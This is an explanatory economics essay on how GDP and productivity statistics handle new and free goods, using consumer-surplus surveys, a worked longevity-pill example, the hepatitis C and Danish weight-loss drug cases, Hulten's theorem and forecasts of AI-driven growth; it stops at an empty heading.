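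Researchers estimate m by offering people money to give up a service. In a study of Facebook in 13 countries, they offered each participant a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to leave the site for a month. They told participants that they would carry out the choices of one person in 50, so a careless answer could leave someone without their account for the month. The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. In earlier American experiments, the median user wanted $37.76 a month to give up Facebook. Brynjolfsson calculates that including Facebook raises average annual growth from 1.83% to 1.87% over 2003–2017.

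Smartphones have a much larger effect, about 0.63 percentage points a year in the 2022 paper. That large estimate relies on narrow evidence, the value that people in a Dutch university laboratory placed on their phone cameras.

The latest surveys cover generative AI. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*) asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum between $1 and $500. The mean value was $124.50 a month and the median about $11.40. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue was about $14 billion in 2025. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the results, reports a surplus of $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.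 The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from new users.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Twelve per cent of users refused even $500, and the researchers capped values at that amount. They call the cap conservative, but it also makes the total somewhat arbitrary. The demand curve they fitted falls so slowly that the mean would be infinite without a cap, and a cap of $1,000 would raise the mean to roughly $200. The answers are also hypothetical, because nobody in this survey had to give anything up. In the Facebook experiments, people asked for more when the choice was real.

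Median valuations of AI tools differ widely between surveys. In surveys from December 2024 and March 2025, the median value of ChatGPT alone was $25 a month, according to preliminary results in Brynjolfsson's presentation. In July 2025, the median for all AI tools together was under $4.

The presentation values 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month per person, but this total does not allow for substitution between them. Someone who lost social media might read more news, so the loss of both would be greater than the sum of their separate values, or smaller if one is useful mainly because of the other. People may also demand payment to give up something they would rather use less. One study cited in the presentation attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

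Some economists object that GDP is meant to measure production, not welfare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, and offer GDP-B as a companion to GDP. Another objection is that advertising already brings free services into GDP. They reply that advertisers pay for the number of viewers, regardless of how much the viewers benefit. Comparison with the past is a harder problem because nobody ran such surveys when radio and television arrived. Comparing today's GDP-B growth with the official GDP growth of earlier decades would therefore make the present look better than it is.

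### Why a sudden arrival loses more

If the good with a reservation price of $100 enters at $90 and its price falls to $10 over the following years, the agency misses only the first $50 of surplus. It observes the price before and after each later decline, so a chained index captures nearly all of the remaining $4,000. If the same good enters at $10, the agency misses the whole $4,050. Final prices and quantities are the same in both cases, but measured real GDP is about 4% lower when the good enters at $10, and so is measured TFP if measured inputs are the same. Later growth rates do not make up the loss, because the index starts from the $10 price.

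*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes new goods as an extreme case of measuring prices only periodically, and free goods as the worst case. Knowing what buyers would have paid for the first units would solve this problem. However, *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones 2026) shows that a new good can lower later measured growth even when statisticians add it to the index correctly.

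When a new good arrives suddenly, economists also have less evidence for a correction. Hausman had to extend the cereal's demand curve to about twice the usual selling price. For a good that has never cost more than a tenth of its reservation price, economists would have to extend the curve to at least ten times the highest price yet charged, with no sales at higher prices to check it against.

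## A worked case: a pill that adds thirty healthy years

A pill that added thirty years of healthy life would be among the most valuable goods ever sold. Its effect on measured growth would depend mainly on the prices its first buyers paid. The LessWrong user maximkazhenkov proposed this test in a 2021 comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* and described three versions of the pill.

The first pill is hard to make, so it starts out very expensive and slowly becomes affordable. GDP rises sharply as the price falls and more people take it. The second pill is very cheap from the start. Its sales add little to GDP, and it destroys so much of the health care industry that growth might even be negative. The third pill ends ageing with a single dose. Once everyone has taken it and immortality is ordinary, sales drop to zero and the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

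The comment contains no figures, so all the numbers for the pill below are invented.

### A pill that starts expensive

Suppose an economy produces $95 million of goods other than the pill every year, at constant prices and quantities. The pill goes on sale in year 1. Each buyer needs one dose, which takes hardly any labour or capital to make, and by the end of year 4 everyone who wants the pill has had it.

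| Year | Doses sold | Price per dose | Pill spending, $m | Nominal GDP, $m | Real growth, % | Real GDP (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | 95 | | 100.0 |
| 1 | 10 | $500,000 | 5 | 100 | 5.3 | 105.3 |
| 2 | 40 | $250,000 | 10 | 105 | 10.6 | 116.4 |
| 3 | 150 | $100,000 | 15 | 110 | 16.5 | 135.7 |
| 4 | 400 | $20,000 | 8 | 103 | 11.1 | 150.7 |
| 5 | 0 | | 0 | 95 | −7.8 | 139.0 |

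Like any new good, the pill enters real GDP at its current value, so growth in year 1 is 100/95 − 1, or 5.3%. From year 2 statisticians can chain. The table uses the Törnqvist formula, a close relative of the Fisher index that weights the growth of each good by its average share of spending in the two years. Only the quantity of pills changes, so the formula reduces to

growth factor = (doses this year / doses last year)^s

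where s is the pill's average share. Between years 1 and 2 that share rises from 5.0% to 9.5%, averaging 7.3%, and sales quadruple. The growth factor is 4 to the power 0.073, or 1.106.

By year 4 real GDP is 51% above its starting level, although nominal GDP never rises more than 16% above it. Real GDP grows by 11% in the last year of sales because the number of doses nearly triples, even though spending on the pill falls by almost half. BEA's Fisher formula would give a total rise of 58%.

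According to the comment, the boost occurs because statisticians keep using the old price until they reset the reference year. If every dose were valued at $500,000, GDP in year 4 would be $295 million, more than three times its starting level. Chaining removes most of that effect, but the remaining growth is very large.

It is probably too large. A chained index assumes that the same people bought pills every year, so it values the first few of year 4's 400 doses at $500,000 each. But the people who valued the pill that highly bought it in year 1 and had no use for another. The year 4 buyers had all turned the pill down at $100,000, so unless they were waiting for a lower price, a dose was worth at most that much to each of them. Their 400 doses were then worth at most $40 million, which would put that year's output no more than 42% above the start.

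### When the sales stop

In year 5 nobody buys the pill, and the economy produces exactly what it produced in year 0. Real GDP falls by 7.8%, because $8 million of output has disappeared from a total of $103 million. In an extreme case of path dependence, the index stays 39% above its starting level because the doses were added at prices of up to $500,000 and removed at $20,000.

The other figures in the accounts are equally odd. Dividing nominal GDP by real GDP gives a deflator 28% lower than in year 0, although every good still on sale costs what it did then. If labour and capital have not changed, measured TFP is 39% higher, even though the economy makes the same output as before.

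The 39% reflects the pill's prices and sales, not the years of life people have gained. A fashionable toy with the same prices and sales would have left the index 39% higher even after children lost interest in it. The figure also depends on when sales stop. If everyone had been treated by the end of year 3, the index would have settled 17% above its start, and if sales had ended after year 1, it would have returned to exactly 100.

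National accountants treat a new house as an investment and count its imputed rent as output every year, but they treat a medicine as consumption in the year someone buys it. They don't impute an annual rent for a body that no longer ages, so the pill's benefit drops out of GDP when its sales do. Sales would not quite reach zero, since children would still be born and would eventually want the pill, but they might support only a very small industry.

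### A pill that is cheap from the first day

Now suppose the manufacturer sells the same 600 doses in a single year for $1,000 each. Spending on the pill is $0.6 million, and real GDP rises by 0.6%. When sales stop, real GDP returns to its original level.

The same 600 buyers paid $38 million in total in the gradual case, so the pill must be worth at least that much to them, or 40% of a year's output. Nearly all of this is now consumer surplus, which appears in neither GDP nor measured TFP. The same discovery raises measured productivity a lot if the patent holder charges $500,000, but almost not at all if the patent holder sells near cost.

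The comment is right that GDP could fall, but this requires a further assumption about health care. Suppose that $9 million of the original $95 million was treatment for diseases of old age, all of it paid out in wages, and that the pill makes this treatment unnecessary. If the workers find no other jobs, GDP is 95 − 9 + 0.6 = $86.6 million, a fall of 8.8%.

Growth accounting would not show a decline in technology, however. The hours those workers no longer work, weighted by their pay, take 9.5 percentage points off growth, and TFP rises by 0.6 points. But if $3 million of the $9 million was the return on hospitals and scanners, and the empty buildings stay in the measured capital stock, labour's contribution is −6.3 points and TFP falls by 2.5%, until statisticians write the buildings off.

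If the health workers move to other jobs in which they are equally productive, they make $9 million of other things and GDP rises by 0.6%. GDP falls only if their new output is worth less than $8.4 million, or 93% of the old. The comment's prediction of negative growth therefore depends on unemployment. It could well be correct for a year or two, because a nurse needs time to retrain as an electrician, but is much less plausible over a decade.

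Even the 8.8% fall depends on how statisticians classify the pill. If they treat the pill and the old treatments as two ways of supplying the same service, as Nordhaus did with candles and light bulbs, then $0.6 million of pills replaces $9 million of treatment at a much lower price, and the quantity of health care does not fall. Real GDP stays level while the workers are idle, and TFP rises by 9.5%. Agencies rarely have the evidence to link a new drug to everything it replaces, so published figures are more likely to show the fall.

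All of these versions leave out longer working lives. If thirty more healthy years raised total hours worked by 20%, with capital unchanged and labour's share at 0.65, output would grow by about 13%. This could easily exceed every other effect of a cheap pill on GDP. Growth accounting would attribute all of this growth to labour input rather than to the technology that kept people well enough to work.

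### Hepatitis C: a cure that used up its patients

The cure for hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, is the nearest real case to a single dose that eliminates demand for itself. The American company Gilead sold two of the most successful drugs, Sovaldi and Harvoni. About 90,000 American and European patients started on them in the first three months of 2015, according to Gilead (2015). Sales peaked that year and then collapsed. The table compares these sales with those of Gilead's HIV drugs, which patients keep taking because they control the infection without curing it.

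| Gilead's sales, $ billion | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C drugs | 19.1 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| HIV drugs | 11.1 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 16.4 |

The first two HIV figures, from Gilead (2017), include some other antiviral drugs. Sales of hepatitis C drugs fell by 85% in four years, while sales of HIV drugs, which do not cure the infection, kept growing.

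Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell only partly because the drugs cured patients. In its *Year in Review 2018*, the company pointed to the "curative nature" of the drugs, and Bloomberg's *Gilead Slips as Sales of Blockbuster Hepatitis Drugs Fade* reported that the patients who were easiest to find had already been treated. But BioPharma Dive noted that rival drugs also took some of the market and forced prices down. Gilead attributed the 2018 drop to lower prices, competition and fewer people starting treatment, and by 2019 it gave lower prices as the main cause. Competitors gained some of the sales Gilead lost, so total spending on these cures fell by less than the drop shown in the table.

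Of these causes, only the fall in patient numbers reduces real GDP, because the deflator removes the effect of price cuts. In 2016, BioWorld reported that Gilead's American hepatitis C sales in one quarter were 37% lower than a year earlier because fewer patients were starting on Harvoni and discounts were steeper. Sales had grown at high prices and were now shrinking at lower ones, a pattern that leaves a chained index above its starting level.

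None of this could have been visible in total GDP. Gilead's American sales of Harvoni and Sovaldi in 2015 were $12.5 billion, less than 0.1% of US GDP. A disease that affects a small part of the population can disappear without changing the growth rate of GDP. A pill that everyone wanted would be visible in GDP if it were expensive.

### Denmark: a drug large enough to move GDP

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss and diabetes drugs Wegovy and Ozempic, is based in Denmark. The country has about six million people, so the company's growth is easy to see in the national accounts. The following figures come from Statistics Denmark's *Medicinalindustri drivkraft bag høj BNP-vækst* (2026).

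| Denmark | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, % | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| From pharmaceuticals, percentage points | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| From everything else, percentage points | −0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Pharmaceuticals as % of nominal GDP | 6.5 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

Without the drug industry, Denmark's economy would have shrunk in 2023. Total value added rose by 16.6% from 2019 to 2025, or by 8.1% excluding pharmaceuticals. Klein and Botev, writing for the OECD, attribute about 40% of Denmark's growth since 2019 to the industry, whose output and employment are concentrated in a single firm.

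In the first half of 2026, the price fell and sales rose, much as in the comment's first version. From the start of the year, an agreement with the American government cut the selling price of some of Novo's drugs by up to 30% and opened public health insurance to more patients. Pringle (2026), in *U.S. demand for Novo Nordisk's weight loss drugs is so huge*, reported that Denmark's central bank raised its growth forecast for the year from 1.8% to 4%. The bank also cited revised GDP figures and stronger growth in other industries, so the drugs explain only part of the increase. GDP in that half-year was 6.0% higher than a year earlier, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Solid fremgang i dansk økonomi i 2. kvartal* (2026). B.T.'s *Dansk økonomi voksede en smule i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported further growth of 0.8% in the third quarter.

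Real output can grow quickly even when prices fall. If a drug's price falls by 30% and the number of doses sold rises by 50%, the company's revenue rises by only 5%, but real output of the drug rises by 50%. Danes can buy less abroad with each dose they export, and American patients and insurers gain from the lower price. The invented pill's buyers and seller were in one economy, but here most of the consumer surplus is in other countries, so Danish GDP would exclude it even if statisticians measured surplus.

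Much of the manufacturing is abroad too. Komatsuzaki (2024), in *Productivity Shocks to the Pharmaceutical Sector and the Danish Economy*, explains that when a Danish company has a foreign contractor make its drugs, Danish statisticians count the sales as Danish exports even though the goods never cross the Danish border. Such exports, from all industries, grew from about 1% of GDP to about 10%. Denmark contributes mainly patents and sales expertise, so the drug industry accounted for 6.7% of value added but only about 1% of jobs.

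Danmarks Statistik's *Stor stigning i industriens produktivitet* (2025) put TFP growth in pharmaceuticals at 21.6% a year from 2020 to 2024, enough to more than double it in four years. Over the same period, output per hour in Danish manufacturing grew by 11.7% a year, and by 3.0% without pharmaceuticals, compared with 1.4% in the European Union. Each extra dose enters real output at a price that patents keep far above its cost, and it requires few extra hours of work in Denmark. Most of its value is therefore counted as TFP growth, even though factories did not become twice as good at making injections.

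Komatsuzaki found little sign that Novo's productivity gains spread to Danish firms outside the industry. The Danish figures are good evidence that a new drug can dominate a country's measured growth for several years. But they don't reliably measure how much healthier anyone has become, because Danish GDP would fall if a foreign rival took Novo's customers, even if every patient received an equally good drug.

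### Is slow takeoff built in?

The comment concluded that growth is a meaningful sign of progress only when new technologies arrive and improve gradually, and that "GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". The slow version of the pill raises GDP by 51% and the fast one by 0.6%, which seems to support this, but the two versions also differ in price. The next table separates the effects of price and speed, using the same 600 doses. It shows how far real GDP is above its starting level in the last year of sales.

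| Price of a dose | Sold over four years, % | Sold in one year, % |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 throughout | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $20,000 throughout | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Falling from $500,000 to $20,000 | 51 | 40 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the price goes through all four stages within twelve months. The manufacturer still collects $38 million, but real GDP jumps by 40% in a single year, so a fast takeoff would be obvious in the figures. In the top row, a cheap pill doesn't show up in the figures, whether it spreads slowly or at once.

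Price therefore matters much more than speed in this example. A new good raises measured growth if many people pay a lot for it, and raises it further if its price then falls while sales increase. Neither condition has to take decades to meet, and gradual adoption alone is not enough, so the comment's conclusion is too strong as a statement about the formulas.

It holds up better as a practical warning, because treatments that spread quickly are often cheap. A treatment that needs rare skills or large factories spreads slowly, and its first buyers pay heavily. One that anybody can copy may reach everyone within months, at a price close to the cost of production. Coey (2026) makes a related argument about life extension, which he thinks advances in AI might bring within reach. He argues that people would spend a large share of their income on it only if extending life turned out to be neither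 too easy nor too hard. If it is too hard, money buys few extra years, and if it is too easy, the years cost almost nothing.

Patents can keep a new drug's price high even when the drug spreads quickly. Novo's drugs spread quickly and stayed expensive, so they raised Danish GDP. If nobody had held the patents and competitors had sold the drugs at cost from the start, more patients could have taken them sooner, and Denmark's statisticians would have recorded much less growth.

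## Adding up industries when only some of them leap ahead

Once statisticians have a price and a quantity for every good, they can calculate how much a gain in one industry adds to the productivity of the whole economy. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved that for small gains, all they need to know about the industry is its sales relative to GDP. Economists have since used this rule to forecast the effects of AI, but its estimates can be far off when a technology transforms an industry.

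### Hulten's theorem

Let Aᵢ be the productivity of industry i and λᵢ its sales divided by GDP. Hulten's theorem is

TFP growth = Σ λᵢ × growth of Aᵢ

Suppose an industry sells $20 billion a year in an economy with a GDP of $100 billion. If it becomes 1% more productive, the same workers and machines produce $200 million more, so TFP rises by 0.2%. Some workers may then change industries, but moving a few hours of work hardly changes total output, because in a competitive economy the last hour is worth the same in every industry. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the theorem holds for any efficient economy, however complicated its supply chains.

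The weights include sales to other firms, so they add up to more than 1. In the United States in 2007, they added up to 1.8. If every industry had become 1% more productive, TFP would have risen by 1.8%, because each industry would also have bought cheaper materials from the others.

If firms charge more than their costs, the theorem can fail even for small gains. A firm with a high markup produces too little, so moving workers to it raises total output even if no firm's technology improves. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), David Baqaee attributes about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 to better allocation of resources among firms.

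### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving. About a fifth of tasks, weighted by value, seemed open to AI, and he expected firms to find AI profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4%, the gain in TFP would be 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the whole decade. The journal version is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025).

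Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year with an estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they used the same formula as Acemoglu and disagreed only about its inputs. Another reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, objected that his forecast left out the most important channels, above all the use of AI in research.

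Acemoglu's forecast is now mainly of historical interest, because he took his cost savings from experiments with early AI assistants for writing and customer service. His figure was low because his inputs were small, not because he used Hulten's theorem, which is a good approximation for savings of 14%. If he had assumed enormous gains in a large part of the economy, the theorem would have given far too high a figure.

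### When the gain is large

Electricity generation and Walmart have similar sales relative to American GDP, so Hulten's theorem gives them equal importance. Baqaee and Farhi point out that losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage than an equal setback at Walmart. For large changes, the effect depends on how easily people can replace one product with another.

Suppose people spend 20% of their income on good 1 and 80% on everything else. The industry making good 1 becomes ten times as productive, and neither industry buys from the other. The elasticity of substitution, θ, is 0.5, so a 1% fall in the relative price of good 1 raises its relative quantity by 0.5%. If good 1's share of spending stayed at 20%, Hulten's theorem would imply a 58% gain in output, since 10 to the power 0.2 is about 1.58.

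To find the true gain, let q₁ and q₂ be the two quantities relative to their starting levels. Total output is

Y = (0.2 × q₁^((θ−1)/θ) + 0.8 × q₂^((θ−1)/θ))^(θ/(θ−1))

With θ = 0.5, all the exponents equal −1, so

Y = 1 / (0.2/q₁ + 0.8/q₂)

If workers and machines cannot change industries, q₁ is 10 and q₂ is still 1. Output is then 1 / (0.02 + 0.8) = 1.22, a gain of 22%.

If they can move, the result is easier to find from prices. Competition keeps each price equal to cost, so good 1 falls to a tenth of its old price relative to wages, and the price of everything else stays the same. The cost of living becomes

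P = (0.2 × p₁^(1−θ) + 0.8 × p₂^(1−θ))^(1/(1−θ)) = (0.2 × √0.1 + 0.8)² = 0.745

The same income now buys 1 / 0.745 = 1.34 times as much. The improved industry's share of the workforce drops from 20% to 7.3%, so its output rises to 3.7 times its previous level instead of ten times. The workers who leave it raise the output of the other industries by 16%.

As productivity in the first industry rises without limit, its term in both formulas approaches zero, and the gain approaches 1/0.8 − 1 = 25% without movement and 1/0.8² − 1 = 56% with it. Both gains are limited because, even when good 1 is no longer scarce, people still want the other goods, which still take work to produce.

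| Productivity of industry 1 | Gain by Hulten's theorem, % | True gain, inputs fixed, % | True gain, inputs mobile, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| 10 times | 58 | 22 | 34 |
| 100 times | 151 | 25 | 49 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 25 | 56 |

The theorem goes wrong because it keeps good 1's weight at 20%. If inputs are fixed, the relative price of good 1 falls to a hundredth of its initial level while its quantity rises tenfold, so its share of spending drops to 2.4%. With θ = 1, the share would stay constant and the theorem would be exact. With θ = 2, buyers would switch readily to the cheaper good, and the true gains would be 105% with fixed inputs and 180% with mobile inputs.

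Baqaee and Farhi's main calibration uses an elasticity of 0.9 between consumer goods from different industries, 0.5 between labour and materials, and almost zero between different materials. Products from competing firms within one industry are much easier to substitute for each other. An AI tool that helps one firm take customers from its rivals may therefore greatly increase that firm's sales, but this increase is weak evidence of what happens when the whole industry adopts the tool.

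These limits apply to the total gain, not to the growth rate in any one year. If the tenfold improvement happened within a year and workers moved quickly, output would grow by 34% that year. The same gain spread over 15 years would add about 2% a year.

Low substitution also makes losses worse. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell about 13% below its trend. Multiplying that shortfall by oil's 1972 share of GDP gives a 0.23% loss of world output. Baqaee and Farhi use the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares and get 0.61%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) treats this asymmetry as a reason for concern about AI, because bottlenecks delay the benefits, but someone who used AI to disable one essential system, such as the financial system, could do great harm quickly.

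### The Baumol effect

If the industry in the example improved by 10% a year, it would become ten times as productive in 24 years. With workers able to move between industries, the economy would grow by 1.9% in the first year but by only 0.7% a year at the end, even though the industry kept improving at the same rate. Its share of spending would have fallen from 20% to 7.3%, so each further improvement would add less to the total. This is the Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in 1967.

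Baqaee and Farhi measured the effect of changing industry weights by recalculating American productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 with the weights fixed at their 1948 values. Economy-wide TFP would have risen by 87% with fixed weights, but it actually rose by 68%. The difference includes the effect of rising incomes, since richer people may spend more on services whose productivity grows slowly.

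An industry can progress quickly without losing share, as Whelan's figures for durable goods show. But the share of American business income paid as a return on computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the source of the figures on computers, applies the same reasoning to tasks. All tasks in the model are essential, and output depends most on the scarcest ones, the "weak links". Either people or machines can perform a task, and firms automate it when machines become cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3.

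Jones and Tonetti first apply the model to American private business since 1950. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. These estimates depend on the number of tasks firms had automated in each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. If firms actually automated tasks half as fast, the lower bound of 3.6 points drops to 0.1.

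They then suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, this gives the 25% limit calculated above. With σ = 0.3, the gain is less than 1% for software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and less than 20% for all cognitive work, which is about a third of GDP.

Those results assume that nobody changes jobs. If all the workers and machines freed from cognitive work could do the remaining tasks equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be 78%. Accountants cannot quickly become electricians, so the lower figure is more realistic for the first few years, but it is too low as a long-run estimate.

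The full model adds research. Automation raises output, part of which funds research, and new ideas improve the machines, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run this model with two sets of numbers. With one set, in which machines everywhere keep improving at the pace seen in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth.

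If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't be infinite, so that date only marks where the model stops being usable.

### Will growth reach double digits?

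Several people in the AI industry expect growth this fast or faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, so their doubts are about the economy rather than the technology.

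Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that expands tenfold in the same period grows by 16.6% a year. Most people who find 15% growth plausible have probably not pictured a tenfold increase. Comparing levels is a useful check on intuition, but it does not show that such an increase is impossible. They also stress that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour.

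In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Buyers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and greatly speeds up technical progress.

The condition about spending, which is the Baumol effect again, fails if people shift their money to scarce materials or to services they want from another person. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from an American think tank, gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, but as people grow richer, many pay for someone to serve it. A task can therefore keep its share of spending on human work even after a machine can do it.

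Moll and Imas have bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning would only weakly support their forecast, since they would also win if growth reached 12%.

A common objection to models with weak links is that they assume AI will never take over some tasks. That assumption matters in the long run. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But when machines improve at the pace of private business, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Growth is slow in those decades because the remaining tasks take time to automate.

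The more important disagreement is therefore about speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to focus research on the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number can grow with investment, which could relieve the shortage of human labour. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation much sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out.

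Speed also explains why models with similar foundations give such different results. Charles Jones co-wrote both the weak-links paper and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the latter's extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Double-digit growth for a few years requires AI to take over many tasks very quickly, though not all of them. There is little historical evidence about automation at that speed, so a model calibrated to past decades cannot rule it out.

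### Held back or mismeasured?

When a spectacular technology has little effect on GDP, bottlenecks may be holding output back, or the statistics may be missing some of the gain. In the example of the tenfold improvement, the gains of 22% and 34% are true improvements in living standards. A better price index would not show a larger gain, because people have little use for so much of good 1 without more of everything else.

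The official method could still get these numbers wrong. If the whole change fell between two annual measurements, the Fisher index would show growth of 69% with fixed inputs and 42% with mobile ones. Both figures are too high, even though bottlenecks had held output back. If the index were chained over many short intervals, it would converge on the true figures. For a new good that is cheap from the start, such as the $1,000 longevity pill, measured growth is instead too low.

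The technology's share of spending can fall in both cases, so a fall doesn't show which explanation is right. Evidence of how much people value the technology is more informative. If they would refuse a large sum to give up something that costs them almost nothing, GDP is missing a real benefit. If they would accept a small sum and are still waiting months for a surgeon or a builder, the bottleneck is real.

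Errors in past statistics can also affect forecasts of bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti take TFP growth from the official accounts, so if those accounts missed some of the gains from earlier machines, their model probably understates how fast machines have improved. Slow measured growth in the future would not prove that people were still doing essential tasks, because measured growth can stay slow even after full automation as new goods arrive.

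## How new goods can lower measured growth while people gain

A new good can slow an economy's measured growth even if statisticians record every price and quantity correctly. If people move much of their spending to a new good whose output grows slowly, that good gains weight in the index and total growth falls, even though people switched because they preferred the new good. This problem is separate from the consumer surplus left out of measured growth when a good is introduced, and a perfect survey of buyers would not remove it.

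Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, has constructed several model economies in which the effect is very large. In all of them, the effect depends on how people change their spending as they become richer.

### When real growth matches well-being

Under homothetic preferences, spending shares do not depend on income. Economists can represent such preferences with a utility function U that rises in proportion when all quantities do, so that U(kx) = kU(x) for any basket x and any number k.

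Suppose that everyone has the same homothetic preferences, and that people consume everything they produce. If good i has price pᵢ, quantity xᵢ and growth rate gᵢ, measured growth is

g = Σ pᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σ pᵢxᵢ

As in Erdil's derivation, prices are proportional to marginal utilities, Uᵢ, which can take their place:

g = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σ Uᵢxᵢ

Since xᵢgᵢ is the yearly increase in good i, the numerator is the speed at which U rises, dU/dt. The denominator is U itself, because differentiating U(kx) = kU(x) with respect to k, at k = 1, gives Σ Uᵢxᵢ = U. This step is Euler's theorem. It follows that

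g = (dU/dt) / U

Measured growth then equals the growth of U. Because U depends only on what people consume now, measured growth no longer depends on the path the economy took. An optional new good also cannot leave real GDP lower than it would otherwise have been, since people could always ignore it and keep their old basket.

### Why people's preferences are not homothetic

The statistician Ernst Engel showed in 1857 that spending patterns change with income. A billionaire spends a far smaller share of income on basic calories than someone who is starving. Preferences also differ between people, so the weights in real GDP depend partly on who has the money.

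Trammell and Jones emphasise a further reason, which is that people can only enjoy so much of any one thing in a day. Most people would choose a basket containing one apple over a basket containing a crumb of bread and a drop of wine. If both baskets were multiplied by a million, most would choose the second, because it would contain plenty of bread and wine, while a million apples are of little more use than a few. Homothetic preferences rule out such a reversal.

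If people can have enough of every existing good, only new goods can make them much better off. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagined a society whose only good is horses. A middle-class person today may well be better off than anyone in that society could be, no matter how many horses they had. If so, no income would be large enough to compensate that person for being able to buy only horses.

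### Full automation with growth of 1.5%

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example with two goods and the utility function

u = ln x₁ + x₂

An extra unit of good 2 always adds 1 to utility, while an extra unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁, which shrinks as people get more of good 1.

| Period | Good 1 | Good 2 | Real GDP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
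| Before year 0 | Grows by 2% a year, up to 1 unit | Does not exist | 2 |
| Years 0 to 14 | Stays at 1 unit | Rises from 0 to 66 units | 30 |
| After year 14 | Grows by 100% a year | Stays at 66 units | 1.5 |

In year 0, a technological advance automates all production and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same at first. Productivity then grows by 30% a year in both industries, and people put all the extra capacity into good 2, because a second unit of good 1 would be worth less to them. With continuous compounding, total output grows 67-fold in 14 years.

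After year 14, productivity grows by 100% a year for good 1 and stops growing for good 2. The price of good 1 falls as fast as its quantity rises, so it keeps 1/67 of all spending. Real GDP grows by 100/67, or 1.5% a year. (Compounded continuously, 100% means a 2.7-fold rise each year. If good 1 only doubled each year, GDP would grow by 1.0%.)

Ten years later, real GDP is 77 times its level in year 0. Without good 2, it would have been about 1.5 million times that level. Yet people are better off with good 2, because they could have kept spending everything on good 1 and chose not to. Statisticians missed no consumer surplus when good 2 was introduced, because its price was then so high that nobody bought any.

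### Food and string quartets

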